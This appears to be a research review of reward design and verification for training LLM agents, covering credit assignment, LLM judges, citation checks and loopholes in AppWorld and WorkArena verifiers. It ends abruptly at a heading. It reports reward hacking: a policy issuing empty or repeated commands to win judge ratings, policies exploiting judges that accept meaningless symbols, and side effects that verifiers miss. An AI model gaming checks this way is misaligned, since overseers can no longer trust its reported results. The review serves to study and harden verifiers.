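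Few of the rewards that developers add to language-model agents take this form. T1's assertion count and LongRLVR's evidence score don't, because the agent keeps the reward it receives from them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which rollouts the policy favours, and that a bonus given at every step can encourage delay. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that when a language model writes a general dense reward, the model's mistakes can change which policy is best.

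The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which real training rarely reaches. An added reward without the guarantee may still produce a better agent, but a developer has to test whether it does.

### Tracing the verdict back to actions

A final verifier often checks several facts before it returns one number. For a flight booking, it might check that the agent completed the booking, kept to the budget and chose the right route. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses those facts to raise or lower the advantage of individual actions, without adding new goals.

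To use VICT, a developer first splits the verifier into separate checks, called atoms, and confirms that together they reproduce the verifier's original scores on test rollouts and on deliberately altered ones. VICT then links an action to an atom only if the log contains evidence of a connection, such as the action changing the relevant record or revealing the relevant fact. It searches for a small set of atoms whose removal would lower the score of a successful rollout, or for atoms whose repair would raise the score of a failed one. This requires no new rollouts because VICT only edits the inputs to the scoring rule.

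The advantage of an action becomes

$$A_t^{\text{final}}=A^{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\text{clip}(A_t^{\text{VICT}},-c,c)$$

where the base advantage is the usual one for the whole rollout, and λ and c limit the size of the correction. If the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the correction is zero.

In the contract rollout where the agent paid the wrong supplier, both failed checks trace back to the payment, so only the payment is eligible for a correction. The search that found the amendment keeps the rollout's negative advantage. VICT can therefore distinguish the mistake from the good work before it, but training still discourages that work.

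Li and colleagues guarantee only that each corrected action has a documented link to a fact that mattered to the verdict. They don't claim that the action caused the result. If an agent has three ways to reveal the same fact, the one it uses receives a correction even though either of the others would have led to the same result.

The gains are large on two standard tests for small agents. With a 1.5B model, success on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 72.8% with GRPO to 91.0%, and success on WebShop's shopping tasks rose from 56.8% to 81.7%. The best of the other credit-assignment methods in the comparison reached 87.0% and 74.7%. In both environments, a developer can break the verifier into parts and trace them, which isn't possible when the verifier is a language model that returns only an overall judgement.

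### Asking a solver about each move

Some tasks have a program that can work out a good next move from any position. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, use such programs to score every move in three puzzle games. A move earns +1 if the solver would choose it or considers it equally good, 0 if it is legal but not among the solver's choices, and −1 if it is illegal. (In Sudoku, a wrong entry also earns −1.)

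For Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver searches for the shortest solutions and accepts every move that starts one of them. For Minesweeper, it calculates the probability that each cell holds a mine from the visible clues alone. At each position, the policy proposes four moves. Training compares their scores, and the game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves.

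| Game | Before training | GRPO, final result only | Solver's score for each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

These gains come both from the scores and from choosing the best of four moves, which steers the policy towards better positions. In Sokoban, scoring moves without the four-way comparison and selection gave 22.6%. Yuan and colleagues also didn't match total computation across methods.

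Even an exact solver's score for a step can differ from the credit that step deserves. In Sokoban, a harmless detour earns 0, but so does pushing a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved, which loses the game. Yuan and colleagues therefore do not claim that their rewards always leave the best policy unchanged.

The scores also have to be reliable. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels of 20% of legal moves, success on Sokoban fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% swapped, it was 16.8%. Both levels of noise removed most of the advantage over GRPO.

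A solver that can judge every move can already do the task, so the method is useful mainly if the skill transfers or if a judge weaker than a full solver is enough. Yuan and colleagues tested the second possibility on τ²-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests. A stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, proposed reference actions at each point, and the policy earned rewards for matching them. Its success rate was 46.4% on new airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and 55.3% on new retail tasks, compared with 43.4%.

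The check certifies that the action agrees with a stronger model, not that it was right. The stronger model also supplies knowledge that isn't available to GRPO. The study doesn't compare the method with imitating the stronger model, so it doesn't show how much the reward itself contributes.

### Replaying a decision against an alternative

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures credit directly, which none of these methods do. Its method, PCCC-RL (short for prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit), goes back to a decision, tries an alternative, and compares the results. The figures below come from the current version of the paper. The first version, which appeared in June 2026 under another title, reported different experiments.

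The agent answers questions that require facts from several passages. It can search, read a passage, check whether a text supports a claim, or give its final answer with a list of supporting passages. The final score Y is 1 if the answer is right and the list matches the annotated evidence exactly, and 0 otherwise. The average of Y is called *joint exact match*.

Before each action, the system saves the state of the tools. This includes things the agent can't see, such as internal counters and the state of the random-number generator. To replay a decision, the system restores that state twice. In one branch it carries out the action that the agent chose, and in the other it carries out an alternative. The same frozen copy of the policy then finishes both branches. The difference in final score is

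$$D=Y^{+}-Y^{-}$$

where Y⁺ belongs to the chosen action and Y⁻ to the alternative. D is 1 if only the chosen action led to success, −1 if only the alternative did, and 0 if the choice made no difference.

A single replay is noisy, but the average over many replays equals the credit

$$\Delta(h,a)=Q(h,a)-B(h)$$

Here h is the history up to the decision, and Q(h, a) is the average final score after action a. B(h) is the average final score after an alternative drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Credit therefore depends on which alternatives are available and on how well the frozen policy completes the rest of the task. If two searches are equally useful, neither gets more credit than the other.

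#### Correcting a prediction with a few replays

Replaying every decision would be too expensive. PCCC-RL instead trains a small network to predict the credit of each action. It then replays an action with a known probability q and uses the result to correct the prediction d:

$$\hat\Delta=d+\frac{S}{q}\,(D-d)$$

S is 1 if the system replays the action and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true credit is 1, every replay gives D = 1, the prediction is 0.2, and the replay probability q is 0.25. The estimate stays at 0.2 when there is no replay and becomes 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 when there is one. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1, which is the true credit, even though the prediction was far off.

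That accuracy on average comes at the price of large swings. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{q}+\Big(\frac{1}{q}-1\Big)(d-\Delta)^2$$

where σ²_D is the variance of the replay results themselves. A better prediction shrinks only the second term. The system spends more replays on decisions where it expects an error to matter, but some decisions have a q of only 0.05, so a correction can be multiplied by 20. In one analysis, the top 1% of decisions accounted for 26% of the total weight in the update.

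The correction still seems worthwhile. On the MuSiQue question set, the full method reached a joint exact match of 36.82%, compared with 34.53% using uncorrected predictions.

#### Why the alternative must not depend on the action

The system samples the alternative action using only the context before the decision. If the sample also depended on the chosen action, training could push the model toward the wrong behavior even if every comparison were accurate.

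The simplest case has two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward equal to the action. The policy chooses action 1 with probability p. As in the grounding example, the gradient for the policy's score is the average of the reward times (a − p):

$$\mathbb{E}[a\,(a-p)]=p(1-p)$$

This is positive, so training makes action 1 more likely. Subtracting a fixed reference b does not change the average update, because a − p is zero on average and so is b(a − p). But if the system always picks an alternative exactly as good as the chosen action, every difference is a − a = 0, and training does not change the policy even though each comparison is correct.

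The same thing could happen if a designer picked alternatives for their similarity to the chosen action. A poor search would then be compared with another poor search and look acceptable. When Meng and colleagues let the reference depend on the action, joint exact match on MuSiQue fell by 1.50 points.

They also tried adding the credit to the reward while still using it as the advantage, which lowered the result by 0.97 points. Using credit as the advantage is a more precise way to optimize the original reward, but adding it to the reward changes the training objective.

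#### Results and costs

Each method trained a 7B model and could generate up to 100 million tokens, including replays. The main baseline had the same access to replays, but it used them to train a scoring model and relied on that model's scores without correction. The researchers repeated each training run with eight random seeds.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
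| Ordinary training, no replays | 51.83% | 31.03% | 1.339 |
| Equal replay access, uncorrected | 52.52% | 32.96% | 1.467 |
| C3, an earlier replay method | 55.82% | 35.93% | 1.539 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.71% | 36.82% | 1.521 |

PCCC-RL scored 4.19 points higher on HotpotQA and 3.86 points higher on MuSiQue than the baseline with equal replay access, and it was ahead in all eight pairs of runs on both. It led C3 by only 0.89 points on each. C3 had a slightly higher joint exact match on a third question set and better word overlap with the correct answers on all three.

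On HotpotQA, almost all of the improvement came from more complete evidence. The share of exactly right answers rose only from 72.07% to 72.84%, while the share of right answers with missing evidence fell from 11.05% to 7.76%. However, the annotations don't list every valid chain of evidence, so joint exact match understates how often the evidence is good. Reviewers examined 120 outputs from PCCC-RL that had the right answer but the wrong evidence list, and found a valid alternative chain in 30 of them.

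The benefit of more accurate credit is hard to see in a single update. Meng and colleagues gave PCCC-RL and an uncorrected method the same model and replay records, then ran one update with each. PCCC-RL was ahead by 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, but both confidence intervals included zero. On MuSiQue, the raw replay differences gave a larger one-step gain than the corrected estimates. The advantage of PCCC-RL appears only over a long run, in which the methods also collect different data.

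In another experiment, the researchers edited the passages to test whether the trained agents respond to the evidence or merely produce the expected answer. When an edit only paraphrased the text, PCCC-RL responded correctly 92.21% of the time. Across four kinds of edits that changed the meaning, it averaged 69.36%, compared with 63.78% for the baseline with equal replay access.

In one example, one passage names a museum's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace. When the birthplace passage was removed, the baseline still named the town, while PCCC-RL reported that the evidence didn't give it. But when a text changed from saying that "none of the six sensors passed" to saying that "not all" of them passed, PCCC-RL wrongly concluded that some had. Better credit assignment couldn't teach that kind of inference because the final reward never tested it.

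PCCC-RL used about 14% more computation than ordinary training for the same number of generated tokens, and about twice as much for the same number of ordinary rollout tokens, which exclude replays. More computation also didn't always give it an advantage. At the largest budget the researchers compared on MuSiQue, PCCC-RL reached 36.81%, below C3 at 37.55% and replaying decisions uniformly at random at 39.47%.

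Wrong verdicts hurt performance more. The researchers flipped some of the verifier's labels during training, two thirds of them into false positives, and kept the evaluation labels correct. PCCC-RL scored 34.95% on MuSiQue with 10% of labels flipped, but 30.21% with 20% flipped, about the same as the baseline's 30.09%. The estimator corrects errors in the predicted credit, but it cannot correct a verifier that gives the wrong score to both the prediction's training data and the replay.

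Replays also require an environment that the system can restore to an earlier state. Meng and colleagues found no mismatch in about 40,000 restorations of the local search tools. The system cannot restore a real bank account after the agent has sent €600, so an agent in the contract task would have to train on a simulated bank.

### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Training on a single final verdict may be difficult partly because the policy makes too few attempts. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that dense rewards often compensate for too little exploration. Their training method, CANOPY, rewards a rollout only if it passes every test.

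If each of n rollouts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a GRPO group mixes successes and failures, and so provides a signal, is

$$P_{\text{sig}}=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If a task has a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 32. CANOPY therefore uses large groups of rollouts and keeps the hardest tasks, which other teams had dropped as harmful. It also penalizes the policy for moving too far from the original model and uses each batch of rollouts for only one update.

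Pu and colleagues trained a 14B model in this way on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. It completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. AppWorld's tests have loopholes, but every system on the leaderboard faces the same ones. Training a 9B model on the same principles raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, by 16.6 points. These results show that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks, though a step-level signal might still have helped.

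There is also evidence that rewarding individual tool calls can reduce performance. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B model on simulated airline requests. It solved 58% of test tasks before training, 68% after training with outcome rewards alone, and 54% after training with added rewards for individual calls.

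The added rewards included 0.3 for a call that only read data and 0.1 for one that changed data without matching the reference solution. But reading calls were equally common in successful and failed rollouts, and 98.5% of the unmatched changes occurred in failed ones. When the researchers set the reward for reading to zero and penalized unmatched changes, the model reached 69.5%.

The 14-point gap is weaker evidence against step rewards than it appears, because Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of it to a lower learning rate in the run with added rewards. The improvement from 68% to 69.5% is a difference of three conversations in a test set of 200.

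Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, cite that study as a reason not to rely on tool-call rewards. Instead, they divide each rollout into stages, such as locating a fault and repairing it, and reward each stage that achieves its goal. Code checks the goals where it can, and a language model judges the rest. Individual tool calls can only reduce the reward, for instance by repeating a command needlessly.

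Without those penalties, the policy learned to get high ratings from the judge by issuing empty or repeated commands, and its score on SWE-bench Verified after 30 training steps was 49.4% instead of 56.0%. In a similar short run, training on the outcome alone improved the model's score for 15 steps, but the score then fell back to about where it started.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the outcome-only baselines used small groups. Yuan et al. and Meng et al. sampled 8 rollouts per task, and Wang et al. sampled 16 in their short comparison. Even with 16 rollouts, a task with a 5% success rate produces a group with both successes and failures only 56% of the time. Pu et al. expect outcome rewards to do badly in these conditions.

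Larger groups have limits too. If the policy completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, a group needs about 23,000 rollouts for a 90% chance of including both a success and a failure. Partial credit or a solver's score can provide a signal with far fewer rollouts. Lean4AgenticRL similarly uses stage rewards only when every rollout in a group fails or at least 75% succeed, and otherwise uses the outcome alone.

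An experiment could settle the matter by training one model on one set of tasks, with and without intermediate rewards, at several group sizes and equal total computation. It would tune the learning rate separately for each reward, judge every model by complete success, and break down the results by how often the model solved each task before training. If Pu and colleagues are right, the benefit of intermediate rewards should shrink as groups grow, except on tasks where the model almost never succeeds. If the benefit persists even where most groups contain both successes and failures, then exploration is only part of the problem, and training also needs to identify which of the policy's decisions mattered.

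## What checks on answers and citations establish

Training relies on a verdict, whether it rewards a whole rollout or a single step. When an agent answers a question about documents, the verdict usually comes from a check on text. The simplest check compares the answer with a key. A second compares the agent's citations with a list of labelled passages, a third uses a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and a fourth uses a model to judge the whole answer. Each check tests a broader and more useful property than the one before it, but its verdict is less reliable.

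Checks on answers and citations can disagree even when each one works perfectly. Suppose three agents report the penalty in the supplier's contract. The answer key lists €600 as the penalty and page 171 as the evidence.

| Answer | Matches the key | Cites the labelled page | Cited page supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600, citing the amendment on page 171 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| €600, citing a list of delivery addresses on page 12 | Yes | No | No |
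| €800, citing clause 14.3 on page 62 | No | No | Yes |

The second answer is correct but unsupported, perhaps because the agent guessed. Page 62 supports the third answer by setting the penalty at 2%, but the answer is wrong because the amendment lowers the penalty. A model that judges the whole answer should accept only the first. But if that model also misses the amendment when it reads the contract, it may accept €800 and reject €600.

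### Matching an answer key

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. Some checkers compare strings, while others allow a numerical tolerance or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. Acceptance certifies that the extracted answer matches the key under the checker's rules, but not that the key is right or that the reasoning is sound.

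Checkers of this kind rarely accept an answer that differs in substance from the key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on a strong open-weight model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. About 99% or more of the answers they accepted were right. However, they recognized only 78% to 95% of the right answers, depending on the checker and the dataset, and only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. In one case, the key gave an angle as π/4 and a checker rejected 45°. (GPT-4o supplied the labels for this test, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.)

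The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve, because their answers are more difficult to match by rule.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a widely used rule checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake in the models' judgments. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

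The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, so it depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the checker. If a policy answers 95% of questions correctly and the checker recognizes 95% of correct answers, nearly half of all rejections are mistaken.

Both studies needed a model to decide which answers were right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is an error. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of mathematics checkers. It scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, and the four accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of these.

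The two lowest figures come from two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify. One reads answers as plain expressions and the other as LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. They disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. For example, it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

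The checker that accepted 87.3% of the rewrites returned no verdict on the rest because it could not read them. It also accepted some wrong answers, predictably, because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. It accepted every off-by-one answer it could read when the key was 10,000 or more, and rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was smaller. It would allow an error of 6 cents on the €600 penalty and €4 on the €40,000 invoice.

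Xin's figures don't show how many right answers a real policy would lose, because policies don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. But if stray punctuation causes most failures, much of the problem should be easy to fix.

A checker built for a particular format can do much better. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a calibrated checker for the outputs of scientific command-line tasks rejected 6 of 400 valid variations and accepted 3 of 800 corrupted outputs. The researchers constructed these test cases themselves, so a policy might still produce valid variations they hadn't anticipated. False rejections remain common where the possible forms of an answer are harder to list. The checker in *SemantEq* (2026) tests whether two formal statements of a theorem are equivalent. It accepted no wrong pairs in its main test but recognized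 only 65.6% of the equivalent ones.

More lenient matching isn't always better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that when a question asks for a simplified expression, a checker should reject an equivalent one that isn't simplified. Otherwise, a policy could pass by copying the expression from the question. They also found ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, which a better way of comparing answers can't fix.

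### Citation precision and citation recall

A match with labelled evidence certifies only that the agent named the listed passages. A developer without such a list can have a model judge whether the cited passages support the claims attached to them. Two measures summarize the results:

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

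Suppose an agent reports that clause 14.3 of the contract sets the penalty at 2%, that an amendment lowers it to 1.5%, and that the company therefore owes €600. Each of these three claims needs only one page as support. If the agent cites page 171 after the second claim and nothing after the others, citation precision is 1 but recall is only 1/3. If it cites all 200 pages after every claim, recall is 1, but only 3 of the 600 citations are useful, so precision is 0.005. The agent therefore has an incentive to add citations only to the claims that are easiest to support if the reward measures precision alone, and to cite every page if it measures recall alone.

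A wrong answer can have perfect citation precision and citation recall. Suppose the agent reports that clause 14.3 sets the penalty at 2% and that the company owes €800, and cites page 62 for each claim. Precision is perfect because both citations support their claims, and recall is perfect because both claims have support. Citation recall counts only the claims that the answer makes, so leaving out the amendment does not lower it. Recall against the labelled evidence would be zero, because the agent never cited page 171. Of the two kinds of recall, only the one that uses labels can reveal missing evidence.

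The judge can also be wrong about what a passage supports. If a claim gives both the new rate and the date it takes effect, the judge might accept a page that contains only the rate. The weak verifier in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues made a similar error when it gave credit for criteria that were only half met.

### A model's verdict on the whole answer

When a model judges an entire answer against a reference answer, its main task is to recognize the same answer in different words. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled a reasoning model's answers to 3,989 advanced questions in mathematics and the sciences. Models trained as verifiers were more accurate overall than general models, but they rejected more correct answers that were expressed differently from the reference. In mathematics, the most accurate verifier was right 83.0% of the time but accepted only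 54.1% of correct answers, while a general 7B model was right 78.2% of the time and accepted 92.0% of them. In this comparison, the judges had to give a verdict almost immediately, with no room to reason first.

Having the key doesn't stop a model from accepting nonsense. Huang and colleagues replaced real answers with meaningless symbols, gibberish and other tricks. Empty symbols, such as a lone opening brace, passed as correct 29.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.4% of the time with the larger, general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. The rate was 0.2% with xVerify-3B, a small verifier trained to output a verdict without any reasoning. (Some policies have found such weaknesses during training, and their real performance then collapsed.)

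Language-model judges without an answer key tend to accept too much invalid work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had labelled part of the feedback. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

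High overall accuracy can hide this weakness because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Keeping only what the first judge accepted would lower the share of invalid feedback from 7.5% to about 6%. If half of the feedback had been invalid, the same filtering would lower that share to about 44%.

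The share of answers that a judge accepts is therefore a poor estimate of the share that are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the bias. Let θ be the true share of right answers, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The expected share of accepted answers is

$$\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

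Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, it accepts 60%, which overestimates accuracy. If 90% are right, it accepts 84%, which underestimates accuracy. The two errors cancel only when 75% of the answers are right. A developer can correct the estimate by measuring q₁ and q₀ on a sample with human labels, if the judge's error rates are the same on new answers.

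Some models lean towards rejecting instead. AceMath-7B-RM, which scores mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, according to figures Gupta and Joshi take from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses a cutoff to turn the model's scores into verdicts, so a lower cutoff would presumably accept more right answers and more wrong ones. In the study of programming feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

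#### Stronger policies are harder to judge

A judge's error rates can also change with the policy it judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap does not simply reflect different problems.

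Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A strong model may overlook one case and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves fewer signs of the error. Errors in the answer keys could also explain part of the gap, because a key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model's answer differs from it.

The judges also made the opposite error, rejecting right answers, especially to hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so they rejected right answers when their own solutions were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in this study rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If a judge of the contract task had to find the penalty itself, it would be least reliable when the amendment was hardest to find.

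More capable judges are usually more accurate but still have biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on comparing pairs of answers. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from the stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Using more judges helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the source is a tool's output

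In the cases so far, the judge could at least consult the same passage as the agent. When an agent uses a tool, that passage is text the tool generates to describe its results. Even if the tool works correctly, the text may omit information that the agent and the judge need.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies a research assistant used at the Pilsudski Institute in New York for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One search for documents from 1920 printed "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched, because the tool fetched at most 20. An agent that read only this output could reasonably report that the archive held 20 documents from 1920, and a verifier that checked the report against the same output could reasonably accept it.

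Jeffries built 40 cases, ten for each of four kinds of missing information. Each case had a misleading version of the output and a repaired version that supplied what was missing. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each answered every version five times, for 1,200 runs in total. Jeffries used eight of the cases to refine the grading instructions, so the table's figures for agents come from the other 32.

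To test the verifiers, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case and showed it to three models, once with each version of the output, which produced 240 verdicts. The answer was the same both times, so only the wording of the output could explain a change in verdict.

| Missing information | Example of misleading output | Agents' answers with unsupported claims, before and after repair | False answers accepted, before and after repair |
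|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the search | Reports a search of the full text after reading only the first million characters | 100%, 8% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Total number of results | Reports 20 documents when 4,772 match | 62%, 0% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | Gives an estimated page number as exact | 100%, 20% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Type of identifier | Gives a document number that looks like a scan number | 100%, 94% | 18 of 30, 14 of 30 |

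For the first three kinds, the repaired wording changed all 90 verdicts from acceptance to rejection. The verifiers also accepted 92% to 95% of the false claims that agents had actually made from these kinds of misleading output.

Relabelling the identifiers barely helped. Users in these cases asked for a scan number that the output didn't contain, and agents usually supplied the document number, even when the output labelled it as a document number. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction. A tool that accepts only values with a scan-number data type would reject a document number whether or not the agent understood the difference.

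In a further experiment, Jeffries varied both the question put to verifiers and the facts available to them. Two verifiers each judged 46 false answers that agents had written from outputs with hidden search limits or missing totals. They accepted 96% when asked whether the output supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. When Jeffries supplied the missing facts, they still accepted 61% if asked about support, but rejected every answer if asked about correctness.

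In most of these cases, therefore, the verifiers accepted a wrong answer because the text lacked the facts that would have contradicted it. Their verdict on whether the text supported the answer was defensible, and a more capable judge with the same text would face the same difficulty.

The rates don't measure how often tools mislead in practice, because Jeffries chose cases around known defects in one system. The agents also received only one output and couldn't search again. Some of the repaired outputs included instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing facts.

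The contract task could fail in the same way. Suppose the search tool reads only the first 150 pages and prints "no amendments found". The agent then reports a penalty of €800 and cites both clause 14.3 and the search. The verifier can read text supporting every claim in the report.

### What text alone cannot show

An accurate citation doesn't show that the agent used the passage to reach its answer. An agent could guess €600, look for a page to cite, and produce the same text as an agent that worked from the amendment. A transcript of the searches would show their order, but not whether the answer depended on what they found. Testing this dependence requires a new run with different evidence, as when Meng and colleagues edited passages to see whether the answers changed.

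Supporting passages also cannot establish that the evidence is complete. The original clause on page 62 supports a penalty of €800, but page 171 amends that clause, and more citations to the original would not make €800 correct. A labelled list of evidence is only as complete as its writer's search. A verifier that searched the whole file could find the amendment, but not a document missing from the file.

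The source may also be false. If page 171 came from a draft that the parties never signed, a citation to it would still support €600, and both the agent and a judge with the same file would have reason to accept the figure. To find the error, they would need the signed contract or confirmation from the supplier. The agent's report that it has paid the €600 must also be checked against the company's ledger or with the bank.

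## What checks on the final state of an application establish

A verifier with access to the company's ledger can look for the €600 payment instead of relying on the agent's report. Many benchmarks for tool-using agents similarly run the agent in a resettable copy of an application, then compare the database or a saved record with what the task required. τ-bench compares the final database of a simulated shop or airline with a goal state. AppWorld tests the changes in its simulated apps' databases. WorkArena sets browser tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for office administration, and checks the record the agent creates by submitting a form.

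These checks leave the agent free to reach the result by any route, and a confident report can't pass for finished work. What they certify depends on how much of the state they compare. A task's *postcondition* is what the agent must change, and its *frame condition* is what the agent must leave unchanged. Let R be the list of record changes that the task requires, and Δ the list of changes that the run made, leaving out fields such as timestamps. The postcondition holds if Δ contains everything in R, and the frame condition holds if Δ contains nothing else. A run that satisfies both has

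$$\Delta = R$$

The lists must count repeats, so that paying the supplier twice satisfies the postcondition but breaks the frame condition.

### Planting errors in correct runs

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested how well two benchmarks enforce each condition. Abrich adapted mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. Abrich edited each benchmark's reference solutions by hand and executed the edited versions through the benchmark's normal actions. A separate check then inspected the resulting state, and the benchmark's unmodified verifier graded the run.

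The separate check is necessary because some planted errors don't affect the result. Following the same musician twice, for example, may leave the same data as following them once. In AppWorld, the check compares how many rows the edited run and the correct run added, changed or removed in each table. In WorkArena, it reads back the saved record. Abrich counted an accepted run as a false positive only if this check confirmed that the run had the wrong effect.

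The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks and 39 WorkArena tasks, with three variants of each task template.

| Planted error | AppWorld verifier | WorkArena verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Missing work or a wrong value | Rejected 168 of 168 | Rejected 84 of 93; the other 9 were harmless |
| An unrequested change | Rejected 9 of 48; accepted 6 harmful duplicates and 33 repeats that added no writes | Accepted 36 of 36 |
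| The correct run for a task that differs in one detail | Rejected 43 of 43 | Rejected 75 of 75 |

The runs with planted omissions or wrong values included some that claimed success without doing anything, skipped the last write, changed a value or never submitted the form. The nine that WorkArena accepted left a correct result because the form already contained the requested value by default. Both verifiers therefore rejected every such run that left an incorrect result. In all 42 false positives in the table, the run did the requested work and also changed something else.

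### A missing count and a vanishing flag

One AppWorld template asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. A correct run sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, a coworker received a duplicate request and notification, but the run still passed. The tests match each new request to an expected share by its receiver, so both requests matched the same share. Another template asks the agent to add songs to a queue, and its tests miss repeats because they compare sets of songs. Runs with the duplicate passed in all six tasks built from these two templates. Repeating the last write also added data in three other templates, but the tests rejected those runs.

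Abrich repaired the tests by adding one assertion per template to check for the exact number of new requests or songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 archived agent runs that had passed the original tests. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked to, which a count of queued songs can't detect.

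WorkArena does have a check for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, and the verifier rejects the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled an extra field. (Abrich had scheduled 84 comparisons, but technical problems spoiled the other 48.)

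BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, calls the verifier after every step, and one step can contain several actions. If an agent fills an extra field and submits the form in the same step, the verifier therefore runs only after the submission. Abrich tested a stricter setup by calling the verifier after every field entry, using 12 different extra fields. The verifier caught all 12 when the extra field was filled first. When the extra field was filled last, it caught the four drop-down menus but gave full reward for the eight fields that held text or a link to another record.

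Abrich attributes this to timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but it reports a change to a text box only when the user leaves the box. If the text box comes last, the user leaves it by clicking the submit button, and the new page erases the flag before the verifier reads it. A repaired copy of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

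### Full reward for a duplicate

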